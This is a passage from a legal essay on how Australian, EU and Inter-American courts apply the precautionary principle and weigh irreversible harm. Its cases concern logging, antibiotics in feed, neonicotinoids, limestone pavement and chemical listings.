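| Giant Burrowing Frog and Large Brown Tree Frog | Probably present; no adequate surveys | No logging before a survey |
| Powerful Owl and Sooty Owl | Some reserves consisted of modelled habitat where nobody had detected either owl | No logging before the state finished reviewing the reserves |
| Spot-tailed Quoll | Threatened with extinction; ideal habitat; no adequate surveys | No logging before a survey in the breeding season, and a review of reserves if surveyors found any |
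| Square-tailed Kite | No threat to its survival shown | No order |
| Trees with hollows | Existing logging conditions were sufficient | No separate order |

Osborn also protected the Long-footed Potoroo, a small marsupial, and two species of glider, but under specific forestry rules that applied once someone had detected the animals. For the other animals, precaution led to orders to gather or review information, and logging could then proceed if the results allowed it. These orders were less burdensome than a permanent ban, which made it easier to call them proportionate.

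The owls show why recovery time matters. They nest in tree hollows, and hollows large enough for them take at least 150 to 200 years to form. A logged forest may look recovered after fifty years but still have nowhere for an owl to nest. The loss is reversible in principle, but not within the period of any forestry plan.

The claim about the kite failed for lack of evidence of a threat. The planned logging would affect one or two per cent of the bird's range of 5,000 to 10,000 hectares, and nobody had shown that it nested in the area to be logged. Osborn found that a mixture of logged, unlogged and regrowing forest would probably still support it. He wrote here of "serious and irreversible" damage, although the code and his own summary of the test use "or". The slip made no difference, because he found no threat to the bird's survival.

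Existing safeguards can also defeat the first condition. Preston cites *MyEnvironment v VicForests* (2012), upheld on appeal in 2013, in which measures to protect threatened animals meant that logging posed no real threat of serious or irreversible damage. Compliance with the radiation standard had a similar effect in *Telstra*. A developer that adopts good enough protections may therefore avoid the shift in the burden of proof. This rewards developers for adopting safeguards, but it also relies heavily on those safeguards working.

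The Leadbeater's possum litigation used precaution for a different purpose, to help decide whether a forestry exemption applied. Australia's main federal environmental statute exempts forestry in regions covered by agreements between the federal and state governments. In *Friends of Leadbeater's Possum Inc v VicForests (No 4)* (2020), a conservation group argued in the Federal Court of Australia that VicForests had lost this exemption by breaching the state's code, including the duty to apply the precautionary principle. Justice Mortimer agreed. *Federal Court orders VicForests to pay costs in Possums case*, a statement by the group's lawyers at Environmental Justice Australia, lists among the findings a failure to avoid "serious and irreversible damage" to the Greater Glider, a tree-dwelling marsupial.

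In May 2021 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia (2021) allowed VicForests' appeal. The appeal succeeded on the ground that forestry operations did not have to comply with the regional agreements to remain exempt from the federal statute, as the North West Star's *Court overturns illegal logging ruling* reported. This ground did not concern the meaning of serious or irreversible damage.

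VicForests won the appeal, but the finding that it had breached the precautionary principle stood. Environmental Justice Australia's *Federal court rules on Possums Appeal* (2021) emphasised that the company had failed on its 30 other grounds. VicForests (2021) described those grounds as alternatives, argued in case the main one failed. According to the Federal Court of Australia's costs judgment, the company abandoned numerous grounds, so a count of 30 defeats overstates the loss. The court nevertheless ordered VicForests to pay half of the conservation group's costs of the appeal.

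Courts in Victoria continued to use the two conditions. In a case about gliders, Justice Richards of the Supreme Court of Victoria (2022) considered the threat and the uncertainty separately. She found that VicForests' operations threatened the survival of native animals and restricted logging. The Court of Appeal upheld her ruling in June 2023, according to the plaintiff, Environment East Gippsland (2023).

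Another 2023 decision could narrow the test. The Full Federal Court dismissed a challenge by Friends of the Gelorup Corridor to an approval under the federal statute. According to the law firm Maddocks, all three judges agreed on the result, but two, Jackson and Kennett, suggested a third condition, that somebody must be postponing protective measures. The principle's wording gives this some support, because it forbids using uncertainty as a reason for "postponing" measures. A minister who approves a project and immediately imposes safeguards could then argue that the principle does not apply. Maddocks considers this interpretation restrictive and a departure from common usage. A case note from EPLA (2024), an association of environmental and planning lawyers, still lists only the two original conditions.

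### Requiring evidence when evidence is missing

Precaution is meant for cases where the evidence is incomplete, yet the Australian test requires evidence of a threat before precaution can begin. Peel argues that this leaves little room to respond to serious but uncertain threats. The test could repeat the failures of conventional risk regulation, which missed unexpected harms and so led to the precautionary principle. She also objects that people must put up with a risk that fails the plausibility test even if the activity causing it has little social value. In her view, a community's judgment that such a risk warrants precaution may be as rational as the scientific one.

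Preston first argues from the text that the principle applies "if there are threats", so a court cannot apply it without finding one. He also infers from the word "scientific" in "scientific certainty" that the threat must be scientifically plausible. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because "scientific" describes the certainty that is lacking, and the statute does not specify how much support a threat needs.

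His practical argument is better. If an implausible threat were enough, anyone could trigger the principle by alleging serious damage, and he sees no precaution that would answer such an allegation except a ban. Bans can also do harm. Refusing the antennas in Cheltenham would have left people with poor mobile coverage because of a danger the experts had ruled out.

Telstra is also a poor example of the problem Peel describes, because evidence was available. Experts had considered the hazard and found no harm. The ozone layer is a better example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone, and other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985. Molina and Rowland's hypothesis would probably have passed the plausibility test, which does not require observed damage. Before they proposed it,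 nobody could have invoked the principle against that danger, but probably no rule short of a ban on new chemicals would have helped.

Peel's objection is strongest when a hazard is plausible but nobody has investigated it. At Brown Mountain the plaintiffs accused VicForests of a "don't look, don't find" mentality, because nobody with suitable experience had searched the forest for the kite's nests. Osborn still relied on the lack of evidence that the kite nested there. But the lack of adequate frog surveys helped the plaintiffs, because other evidence indicated that the frogs were probably present.

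An earlier case applied precaution more generously. In *Leatch v National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993), a New South Wales judge refused a licence to kill or take endangered animals for a new road because so little was known about two threatened species, one of them the Giant Burrowing Frog. He left open the possibility of a licence once more was known. Even there, scientists had identified the frog and the law already listed it as endangered.

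A new kind of hazard may have no such record. Someone must then produce enough evidence to satisfy the first condition before the developer has to prove anything, and the developer has little reason to help. At Brown Mountain, the conservation group did much of this work. It had surveyed the district's wildlife since 1992, and its findings led the government to suspend logging there while officials investigated.

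## The EU precautionary principle and its test of risk

European Union law does not require a threat of serious or irreversible damage, which is the first condition in the Australian courts' test. An EU authority can take precautions against a harm that is reversible and not especially serious, as long as scientific evidence supports the risk and the risk exceeds what the authority considers acceptable. Irreversibility is one factor the authority weighs in deciding what is acceptable.

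The principle has been in the EU's treaties since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, EU environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", as well as on the principles that authorities should prevent damage, deal with it at its source and make the polluter pay. The article does not define precaution. Governments signed the Maastricht Treaty four months before the Rio summit adopted Principle 15. The nearly identical Bergen wording was already almost two years old, but they did not use it.

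The Court of Justice defined the principle in a 1998 case about BSE, or mad cow disease. It held that when risks to human health are uncertain, the EU institutions may act before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". Bándi quotes this ruling, then describes precaution as applying to serious effects "with a potential of being irreversible", but the passage he quotes does not require the effects to be potentially irreversible. The passage also concerns health, although the treaty mentions precaution only in connection with the environment.

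Judges now treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that guides how authorities use their powers in many fields. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union described it as requiring authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks" to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. On this description, the duty applies only when authorities exercise powers that other rules have given them, so the principle does not itself give an authority power over a product.

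### The Commission's conditions for acting

The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, intended to use the principle. The Communication is guidance and does not change the treaty, but the courts have since used it to judge the Commission's own decisions.

The Communication reproduces Principle 15 in its account of international law but sets a different trigger for the EU. Precaution applies when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that dangerous effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. The trigger therefore depends on how much risk the EU has already decided to accept. Suppose scientists suspect that an additive makes five people in a million ill each year. An authority has grounds for precaution if it accepts only one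 such illness in a million, but not if it accepts ten.

The Communication lists reversibility among the factors a scientific evaluation should cover, along with the likelihood, extent, persistence and delay of the damage. The guidelines also start from risks that may have "serious consequences" if nobody acts, but the passage on the trigger does not repeat the word "serious". Under that passage, authorities should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Preston later took a similar position in *Telstra*.

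An authority that decides to act has to meet several conditions, which the Commission applies to all its management of risk:

- The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- It must not treat comparable situations differently without objective grounds.
- It should be consistent with measures in similar areas where the scientific data are complete.
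- The authority must compare the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, including non-economic ones such as public acceptability.
- The authority must review the measure as the science develops, and may keep it only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high.

An authority may also decide to do nothing, or to fund research or warn the public.

The section on proportionality contains an idea close to irreversibility. Some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, and the Commission points out that authorities can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. In such cases, a strict early measure may be proportionate even though nobody has yet fallen ill.

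Article 7 of the *General Food Law*, the EU's basic regulation on food safety, allows provisional measures where an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" and scientific uncertainty persists. The effects do not have to be serious or irreversible. The measures must restrict trade no more than is needed to achieve the chosen level of protection.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

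The leading case on what counts as enough evidence is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided in September 2002 by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also used against human infections. The concern was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that this resistance would spread to people. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban.

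The evidence was mixed, as Olivier Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had already banned the additive based on a report from its veterinary laboratory, which conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and considered a full risk assessment impossible without figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats that provided new evidence of resistance transfer. The committee replied, without giving reasons, that the study contained no new information.

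The court upheld the ban. The institutions did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious its effects would be, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, which the court described as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The rest of the judgment makes better sense if this means that the reason for suspecting harm needs support, rather than that the harm itself must be verified. Read literally, the phrase would mean that precaution never applied, because a verified risk is no longer uncertain.

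That support must come from a risk assessment, in which independent experts examine the best available data, even if the data are too poor for a complete assessment. The institutions may reject the experts' conclusions, as the Council partly did here, but their reasons must meet at least the same scientific standard. The committee's brief reply on the rats study was not a proper scientific opinion, but the court accepted the study anyway because it found that the institutions already knew enough to judge it.

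How much risk to accept is a political decision. The court observed that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities. Scientists could therefore estimate how likely resistance was to spread, but not decide how much of it the public should accept.

Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully. The court answered that resistance had appeared worldwide and was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" with significant long-term effects on public health. Irreversibility gave the possible harm more weight and helped to justify protecting medicines that doctors rarely used at the time, but the court did not make it a condition for acting. The ban would probably have satisfied a "serious or irreversible" test too, so *Pfizer* does not show what difference it makes that EU law lacks this requirement.

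### Evidence of a specific risk

A year later, in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held a national government to the rule that precautionary measures cannot rest on hypothetical risk. Italy had temporarily restricted foods made from genetically modified maize. The foods contained residues of protein from the added genes, but companies had put them on the market through a simplified procedure for products "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. According to *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the ruling, this was the first time the court directly invoked precaution when considering a member state's power to impose a provisional ban.

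Italy relied on a safeguard clause, which the court treated as an expression of the precautionary principle. The government needed a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed, with evidence of a specific risk from the foods in question, not just general worries about genetically modified food. But the court did not set the standard very high, because the simplified procedure had involved only a limited safety analysis and any ban would be temporary.

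This partly answers Peel's worry about hazards that nobody has investigated. A company that brings a product to market with little testing cannot insist that the government meet a demanding standard of proof before restricting the product. But the government still needs some specific evidence, so a hazard that nobody has looked for does not meet the test.

Under the courts' usual formula, which they repeat in the Bayer cases, an authority may adopt restrictive measures if two conditions hold. The available studies must be too inconclusive to establish whether a risk exists or how large it is, and "the likelihood of real harm" must persist "should the risk materialise". The formula does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible.

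The second part is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the harm that would follow if the risk materialised. Suppose someone suspects, on almost no evidence, that a food dye destroys people's kidneys. If the suspicion is right, real harm is certain, so the dye satisfies this part of the formula. But the dye fails a separate requirement, which the General Court stated in *Bayer*, that the available scientific data must adequately support the risk.

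The other limit on precaution, that authorities may not insist on zero risk, has not changed in two decades. In January 2024 the General Court cited *Monsanto Agricoltura* for this rule in Symphony Environmental Technologies' case against the European Parliament.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

The Bayer litigation gives the most detailed account of the evidence an authority needs. In 2008 and 2009, the misuse of products containing neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, led to losses of honeybee colonies. Two studies published in *Science* in March 2012 concluded that ordinary levels of two neonicotinoids could considerably affect colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, reported in January 2013 that several uses posed a high acute risk to bees, including from dust that drifted from treated seed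 during sowing. It also listed many gaps in the data.

In May 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides. It prohibited most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, and all use by non-professionals. Bayer and Syngenta, which made the insecticides, challenged the restrictions. The General Court dismissed their case in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

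Under EU pesticide law, a manufacturer that wants approval for a substance must prove that the substance meets the approval criteria. To withdraw or amend an approval before it expires, the Commission must show that the substance no longer meets them. It can do so with "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, even if the science remains unsettled. The General Court denied that this reversed the burden of proof, but the Court of Justice held that once the Commission has produced such evidence, the burden returns to the manufacturer.

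This resembles the shift in *Telstra*, but it has a firmer basis because the pesticide legislation placed the burden on the manufacturer from the beginning, whereas Preston derived the shift from the purpose of precaution. The manufacturer had to show that its product met the approval criteria, but unlike in *Telstra*, no one had to assume that the damage would happen.

The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's argument that the Commission should have waited for better data, because precaution applies when scientific uncertainty makes an exhaustive risk assessment impossible. The Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to carry out new ones. It also did not need stronger evidence against an approved substance than against a new one.

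One gap in the evidence was how many individual bee deaths a colony could withstand. The law protects the survival and development of colonies, and scientists agreed that a greater risk to individual bees meant a greater risk to the colony. The courts allowed the Commission to act without knowing how many deaths were too many. This was a reasonable use of precaution, because the mechanism of harm was well supported and only the threshold was unknown.

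The rule against hypothetical risk was harder to apply to uses that EFSA had not assessed. EFSA had examined treated seeds and granules, but the Commission also restricted spraying on leaves. The General Court held that the Commission could do this only if it could reasonably assume that spraying posed similar risks. The Court found the studies on the insecticide's downward movement from the leaves too weak to support that assumption. But it accepted that roots could take up spray that landed on the soil, and it upheld the restriction on that basis alone.

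There was less evidence for the ban on amateur use. Neither side had shown how often amateurs misused the products. In one survey, 34 per cent of respondents said they read pesticide labels "sometimes" or "never". The General Court concluded from this and the products' high toxicity that the Commission could prohibit even indoor use, since some people might be tempted to take the products outside. The Court of Justice agreed and added that authorities may consider whether they can enforce the instructions. That is a sensible consideration, but the survey did not show that people who don't always read labels use indoor products in the garden, so this part of the ban was based on little more than a guess.

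### How much of an impact assessment

The Commission's own guidelines required it to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Bayer complained that the Commission's comparison was little more than a four-point summary of an industry study. The summary was in an annex to a note for the responsible commissioner, in which the Commission admitted that it lacked a complete overview of alternative products.

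The General Court held that this was enough. The guidelines do not prescribe a format, and exact figures are usually impossible when the size of the risk is unknown. The Commission had to inform itself of the likely effects and take them into account. It knew the industry's predictions about the economy and employment, and knew that farmers in some member states had managed without the products.

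On the same day, however, the General Court annulled restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, in a case that the chemical company BASF had brought. According to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had imposed them without any prior impact assessment. An assessment can therefore be short, but the Commission cannot skip it. The Court of Justice later weakened this requirement somewhat by leaving open whether the provision on reviewing approvals creates an independent duty to analyse costs and benefits.

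### What the missing trigger changes

EU law does not require harm to be irreversible, so it can apply to harms that people can easily undo. Suppose several small studies link a new sweetener to headaches that stop when people give it up. The harm is reversible and probably not serious, so it would fail a "serious or irreversible" test. Under the General Food Law, a regulator could still restrict the sweetener while scientists carried out better studies.

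The wider test also helped in the neonicotinoid case. Beekeepers can often replace a lost honeybee colony, but a local population of wild bees may never recover. Under a test of irreversibility, the parties could have spent years arguing about which loss mattered and how long recovery would take. Under the approval criteria, the Commission only had to consider whether the effects on colonies were unacceptable.

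The disadvantage of the EU test is that it gives permanent losses no special treatment. An EU authority *may* consider "the persistency or reversibility" of effects when it decides how much risk to accept, but the General Court did not say how much weight reversibility should have. To protect the obscure beetle, an EU authority would therefore have to decide how much the species matters, as a regulator using Preston's list would.

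Because the EU principle has no trigger of serious or irreversible damage, it also relies on proportionality to limit precaution. The Court of Justice requires a measure to be appropriate and necessary for its aim. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least restrictive, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. A warning label on the sweetener might pass this test, while a ban might fail it. Proportionality therefore allows a small precaution against a small harm like the headaches, which a trigger would have excluded from the start.

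Proportionality restrains EU authorities less than this definition suggests. The General Court gives environmental protection precedence over economic considerations, even when the cost to some businesses is substantial. It also upheld the restrictions on spraying and amateur use because they were not "manifestly inappropriate", a much easier standard to meet than being the best available choice. This leniency matters more when a wider range of harms can justify precaution.

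### Discretion and judicial review

An authority has wide discretion when it both chooses the acceptable level of risk and decides whether a product exceeds it. Critics fear that it could invoke precaution against products it dislikes and ignore similar risks elsewhere. The Commission itself warned in its Communication against using precaution as disguised protectionism.

Some judgments support the criticism. In *Alpharma*, decided on the same day as *Pfizer*, the Commission had not asked its scientific committee about bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic at issue. The court still upheld the ban, because the institutions could rely on the committee's opinions about other antibiotics and on reports from other scientific bodies. In *Bayer*, the General Court held that a company challenging the Commission's assessment of complex facts must produce enough evidence to make that assessment implausible,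 and that it is not enough to show that another assessment is more convincing.

The courts reply that they review how an authority reaches its decision. They check whether it followed the procedure, stated the facts accurately and avoided manifest errors and misuse of its powers. The authority must also examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. Segnana supports this division of labour because judges should not choose between scientific opinions and scientists should not decide which risks society accepts.

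This review catches some failures, as the fipronil judgment shows. It is less useful against an authority that assesses the evidence properly but sets the acceptable level of risk unusually low for one product. The best check on that may be the Commission's requirement of consistency, because a company can point to comparable risks that the authority tolerates, although these are hard to find for a new technology.

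Precaution can also restrict an authority's freedom to approve products. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an "inner limit" on the institutions' discretion. In a 2007 case that Sweden brought over the weedkiller paraquat, the court held that if a pesticide is safe enough only when its use is restricted, the Commission must establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the restrictions will work before approving it. The Commission therefore needs stronger evidence to approve a pesticide that depends on safeguards than to restrict one because of doubts.

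That difference matters when the Commission presents safeguards as a form of precaution. In a dispute over renewing the approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, it argued that it had respected the precautionary principle by imposing strict measures to reduce the risk, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Case Law*. It also claimed wide discretion to consider available alternatives and the socio-economic effects of renewal. If the paraquat standard applies under the current pesticide regulation, that discretion cannot replace evidence that the safeguards work.

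## Irreversibility as a reason to refuse, to restrict or to act urgently

In the Australian cases, courts used irreversibility to help decide whether the precautionary principle applied. Courts and regulators also consider irreversibility at later stages. They may refuse a project because the loss would be permanent, treat permanence as one of several reasons to restrict a chemical, or order someone to stop immediately because a later judgment could not repair the damage.

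### A road across a limestone pavement

In November 2008 Ireland's planning board, An Bord Pleanála, approved a bypass around the city of Galway. Part of the road would cross the protected Lough Corrib site and its limestone pavement, a landscape of bare rock with plants growing in the cracks. Limestone pavement is a "priority" habitat under the EU's Habitats Directive, meaning it is in danger of disappearing. The road would permanently destroy 1.47 of the site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement, about half of one per cent.

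Under Article 6(3) of the directive, authorities may approve a project only after making sure that it "will not adversely affect the integrity of the site". The board accepted that the road would have a severe local impact but concluded that the site would keep its integrity. Peter Sweetman challenged the approval, and the case reached the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether precaution ruled out any project that would permanently destroy part of such a habitat. The Irish government and the European Commission agreed with Sweetman on the effect of the loss, while the British government supported the board.

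In *Peter Sweetman and Others v An Bord Pleanála* (2013), the court agreed with Sweetman, reasoning that a site keeps its integrity only if the features that justified its protection endure. At Lough Corrib these features included the limestone pavement, which "once destroyed, cannot be replaced". A project that causes the "lasting and irreparable loss" of even part of such a habitat therefore harms the site's integrity, and the authority cannot approve it under Article 6(3).

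The board had compared the size of the loss with the size of the site, a comparison the court's reasoning largely rules out. One argument for the court's approach is that permanent losses add up, whereas a habitat that grows back can recover between projects. About 180 projects of this size would remove all the pavement, yet each developer could say that half a per cent hardly matters.

The rule can still produce odd results. Suppose a builders' depot would flatten ten hectares of protected meadow that would grow back within three years. The court wrote of "lasting" effects, so an authority might be able to approve the depot while refusing a road that would destroy one hectare of rock. This makes sense if the main concern is what will be left in fifty years, but less sense for animals that need the meadow in the meantime.

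The court also held that Article 6(3) incorporates the precautionary principle, because an authority must refuse consent if reasonable scientific doubt remains about lasting harm. This is much stricter than Principle 15, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. But the strictness hardly mattered in Galway, where everyone knew that the road would destroy the rock but disagreed about whether so small a loss harmed the site's integrity. The court answered that question by looking at whether the loss was permanent.

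Article 6(4) allows a state to approve a project refused under Article 6(3) if there are no alternatives and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". If the site has a priority habitat, the state can rely on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, but must ask the Commission for an opinion before relying on any other reason. In either case, the state must compensate for the damage, to protect the coherence of the EU's network of conservation sites.

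Compensating for the loss of limestone pavement is difficult because nobody can make more of it. The state could protect other areas of pavement, but there would still be less of it than before. In *Sweetman*, irreversibility moved the decision out of ordinary planning and into a procedure in which the road could still be approved, but its supporters would have to show much more.

### A prohibition without exceptions

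The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its Advisory Opinion 32, on the climate emergency. Chile and Colombia requested the opinion in January 2023. Over 600 participants sent more than 260 written observations, the most in the court's history (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). The court adopted the opinion on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July.

A majority of the judges held that international law contains a peremptory prohibition, or *jus cogens* norm, against certain irreversible damage to the environment. States cannot set such a norm aside, even by treaty. The usual examples are the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) calls the opinion the first in which an international court explicitly gave this status to the obligation not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and the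 global environment.

The prohibition covers human conduct that "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem". The majority based it on the principle of effectiveness, the idea that judges should interpret rights so that they have a real effect. Roughly, the majority argued that states may never take away certain rights, such as the right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that these rights have no real effect if the conditions for life are gone. States must therefore not destroy those conditions.

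Harm can be permanent without breaching this norm. The loss of 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement is irreversible but does not upset the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes the prohibited harm as "massive and irreversible", which means it must be both. The word "may" extends the prohibition to risks but does not specify how likely the damage has to be.

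The court split four to three on this point. The president, Nancy Hernández López, dissented, as did Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg. Hernández López also voted against a separate point of the opinion, in which the majority recognised nature as a holder of rights.

In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López* (2025), the judge calls the court's opinion a historic milestone and agrees that the environment needs strong legal protection. She objects to rights for nature because she thinks granting them goes beyond a judge's job. The American Convention on Human Rights, which the court interprets, defines a person as a human being, and states consented to it on that basis. If states want to protect rivers and forests as holders of rights, she argues, they can amend the convention or adopt a new treaty.

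An objection based on consent is even stronger against a peremptory norm. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that nobody may depart from it. The argument from effectiveness gives states a reason to accept such a norm but does not show that they have accepted it. Nearly every state has joined the UN climate convention, but its precautionary clause uses "should" and comes with a provision on cost, so it is poor evidence for a ban without exceptions. DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* also finds gaps in the court's reasoning, several of which Hernández López and Pérez Goldberg had already pointed out. A 2026 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, calls this part of the opinion its "most legally audacious" in terms of the formal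 sources of law.

An absolute ban would also be hard to apply. Such bans work best when it is easy to tell who has broken them, as with torture, but damage to the climate comes from the combined emissions of every country. If one coal-fired power station counts as conduct that may irreversibly affect the ecosystem, then much ordinary activity is illegal, and no government could defend it by pointing to people's need for electricity. If one power station does not count, it is hard to say how many would. Judges would probably end up considering costs and benefits anyway when deciding what conduct the ban covers.

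For now the opinion is advisory, so it does not order any particular state to stop doing anything. Its influence depends on whether national courts and other international judges accept the norm.

### Chemicals of "equivalent concern"

Irreversibility plays a smaller part in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals. Article 57 sets out which chemicals count as "substances of very high concern", including those that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and some that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Once the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) puts a substance on its candidate list, suppliers must tell customers about it, and the EU may later require companies to get authorisation to use it.

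Article 57(f) covers dangerous substances that fit none of the named groups. It requires "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" on human health or the environment, as the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes it in a case brought by the company Chemours. These effects must also raise "an equivalent level of concern" to those of the other listed substances, so the authority has to compare unlike things, such as asthma and cancer. The provision does not mention irreversible effects, but irreversibility has become one of the points of comparison.

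One dispute was about HHPA and MHHPA, two industrial chemicals that are respiratory sensitisers, meaning they can make people's airways allergic. ECHA listed them under Article 57(f), and companies including Hitachi Chemical Europe and Polynt asked the EU courts to annul the listings. The General Court of the European Union ruled against the companies in *Hitachi Chemical Europe and Others v ECHA* (2015) and in a parallel case the same day. According to Counsel's *Hitachi Chemical Europe GmbH and others v European Chemicals Agency*, the court held that the wording of Article 57(f) did not exclude respiratory sensitisers.

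Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on how it is described, as with respiratory sensitisers. When a worker breathes in a sensitiser, the immune system may start to react to it as a threat, and from then on even a small amount can bring on asthma. The sensitivity often lasts for life, but the attacks may become rarer or stop if the worker moves to another job. The harm is therefore irreversible if it is defined as the sensitivity, but at least partly reversible if it is defined as the attacks. If irreversibility were a threshold, this choice could decide the whole case. Because irreversibility is only one factor, ECHA can consider both the lasting sensitivity and the chance of avoiding attacks.

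The Court of Justice dismissed the companies' appeals in March 2017. Fieldfisher, the law firm that represented them, nevertheless presents the judgments as a useful precedent in *Article 57(f) REACH*, because the court held that a listing under Article 57(f) could not rest on hazards alone. A hazard is the harm a substance can do, while risk also depends on how much of it people encounter. A company can therefore argue that its workers have little contact with the chemical, even if it cannot dispute that the effects of exposure would be permanent.

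The other main series of cases was about bisphenol A, which manufacturers use to make hard, clear plastics and the linings of food cans. ECHA first listed it because it harms reproduction. In July 2017 the agency added, under Article 57(f), that it disrupts human hormones, and later added its effects on the environment. PlasticsEurope, the manufacturers' association, unsuccessfully challenged each decision. The General Court upheld the listing for effects on human hormones in September 2019, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2021). The last appeal, about the environmental effects, failed in March 2023, as Food Packaging Forum's *EU Court of Justice rules in favor of ECHA* reported.

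ClientEarth's *The identification of "substances of very high concern"* (2020) explains that the General Court let authorities establish equivalent concern with information on a range of criteria, including the type of effect, whether it is irreversible and how long it takes to appear. The criteria are "non-exhaustive and non-cumulative", so an authority may add others and need not satisfy all of them. On this reading, a company cannot defeat a listing simply by proving that the effects wear off. A permanent effect does not automatically justify a listing either, since a faint permanent stain on the skin would hardly cause as much concern as cancer. ClientEarth is an environmental law charity that favours strict control of chemicals, and a manufacturer's lawyer might describe the criteria more narrowly. But the wording of Article 57(f) supports ClientEarth's main point, because it does not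 make irreversibility a condition.

Irreversibility and delay are separate criteria, but a harm is worse when it meets both. If a chemical disturbs a child's development before birth and the effects appear only twenty years later, it is too late to prevent the exposure. People who suffer a quick reaction at least have a chance to avoid the substance before it does more damage.

The Commission gave irreversibility a more visible role when it listed PTBP, another chemical that disrupts hormones. As recorded in a later case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, it considered the effects about as severe as those of hormone disrupters already on the list. It also noted that the effects observed in fish were irreversible and "may be relevant for wildlife populations", and that it seemed difficult to work out a safe level of exposure. Even if affected fish never recover, the population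 can still recover if enough unaffected fish survive and breed. The Commission's phrase "may be relevant" leaves open whether the harm to populations would also be irreversible.

In these cases irreversibility made it easier to compare a new kind of harm with cancer or infertility, but nothing suggests that it would have been enough by itself. Because the factors have no fixed weights, decisions are hard to predict. A manufacturer may know that ECHA will consider irreversibility but not how much difference it will make. This unpredictability is easier to accept for a listing than for a ban, because most uses can continue while the authorities decide what else to require.

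### Stopping the loggers in Białowieża

Courts can also order someone to stop an activity before deciding who is right, but usually only if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Under EU law, the harm must be serious as well, the applicant must have an arguable case, and the judge must weigh the interests on both sides.

The Białowieża Forest, on Poland's border with Belarus, contains some of the last old lowland forest in Europe. In 2016 the Polish government approved a large increase in logging, which it said would control an outbreak of bark beetles. The European Commission sued Poland for breaching EU conservation law. It also asked the court to halt the logging immediately, without waiting for Poland's response, because of "the risk of serious and irreparable damage" (*European Commission v Republic of Poland*, 2017).

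The Vice-President of the Court of Justice granted this provisionally on 27 July 2017. According to Verfassungsblog (2017), Poland kept logging, and in September the Commission asked for a financial penalty. Fifteen judges heard the matter in October. On 20 November they ordered Poland to stop, except where felling was strictly necessary for public safety, such as when an infected tree might fall on a road.

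The judges could accept the argument for urgency without finding that the logging was illegal. It is often reasonable to prefer a mistake that people can correct. If the judges stopped the logging and Poland won, the foresters could start again, but if they waited for the final judgment and the Commission won, the loggers would already have felled old trees that would take generations to replace.

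Poland argued that stopping the logging might also do permanent damage, because the beetles would destroy the forest if foresters did nothing. This is Sunstein's point about "irreversibilities" on both sides, though here each side claimed to be protecting the same trees. The judges were not convinced that the beetles would do irreparable damage in the few months before a judgment. That question was much easier to answer than the broader one of whether logging was the right way to deal with beetles.

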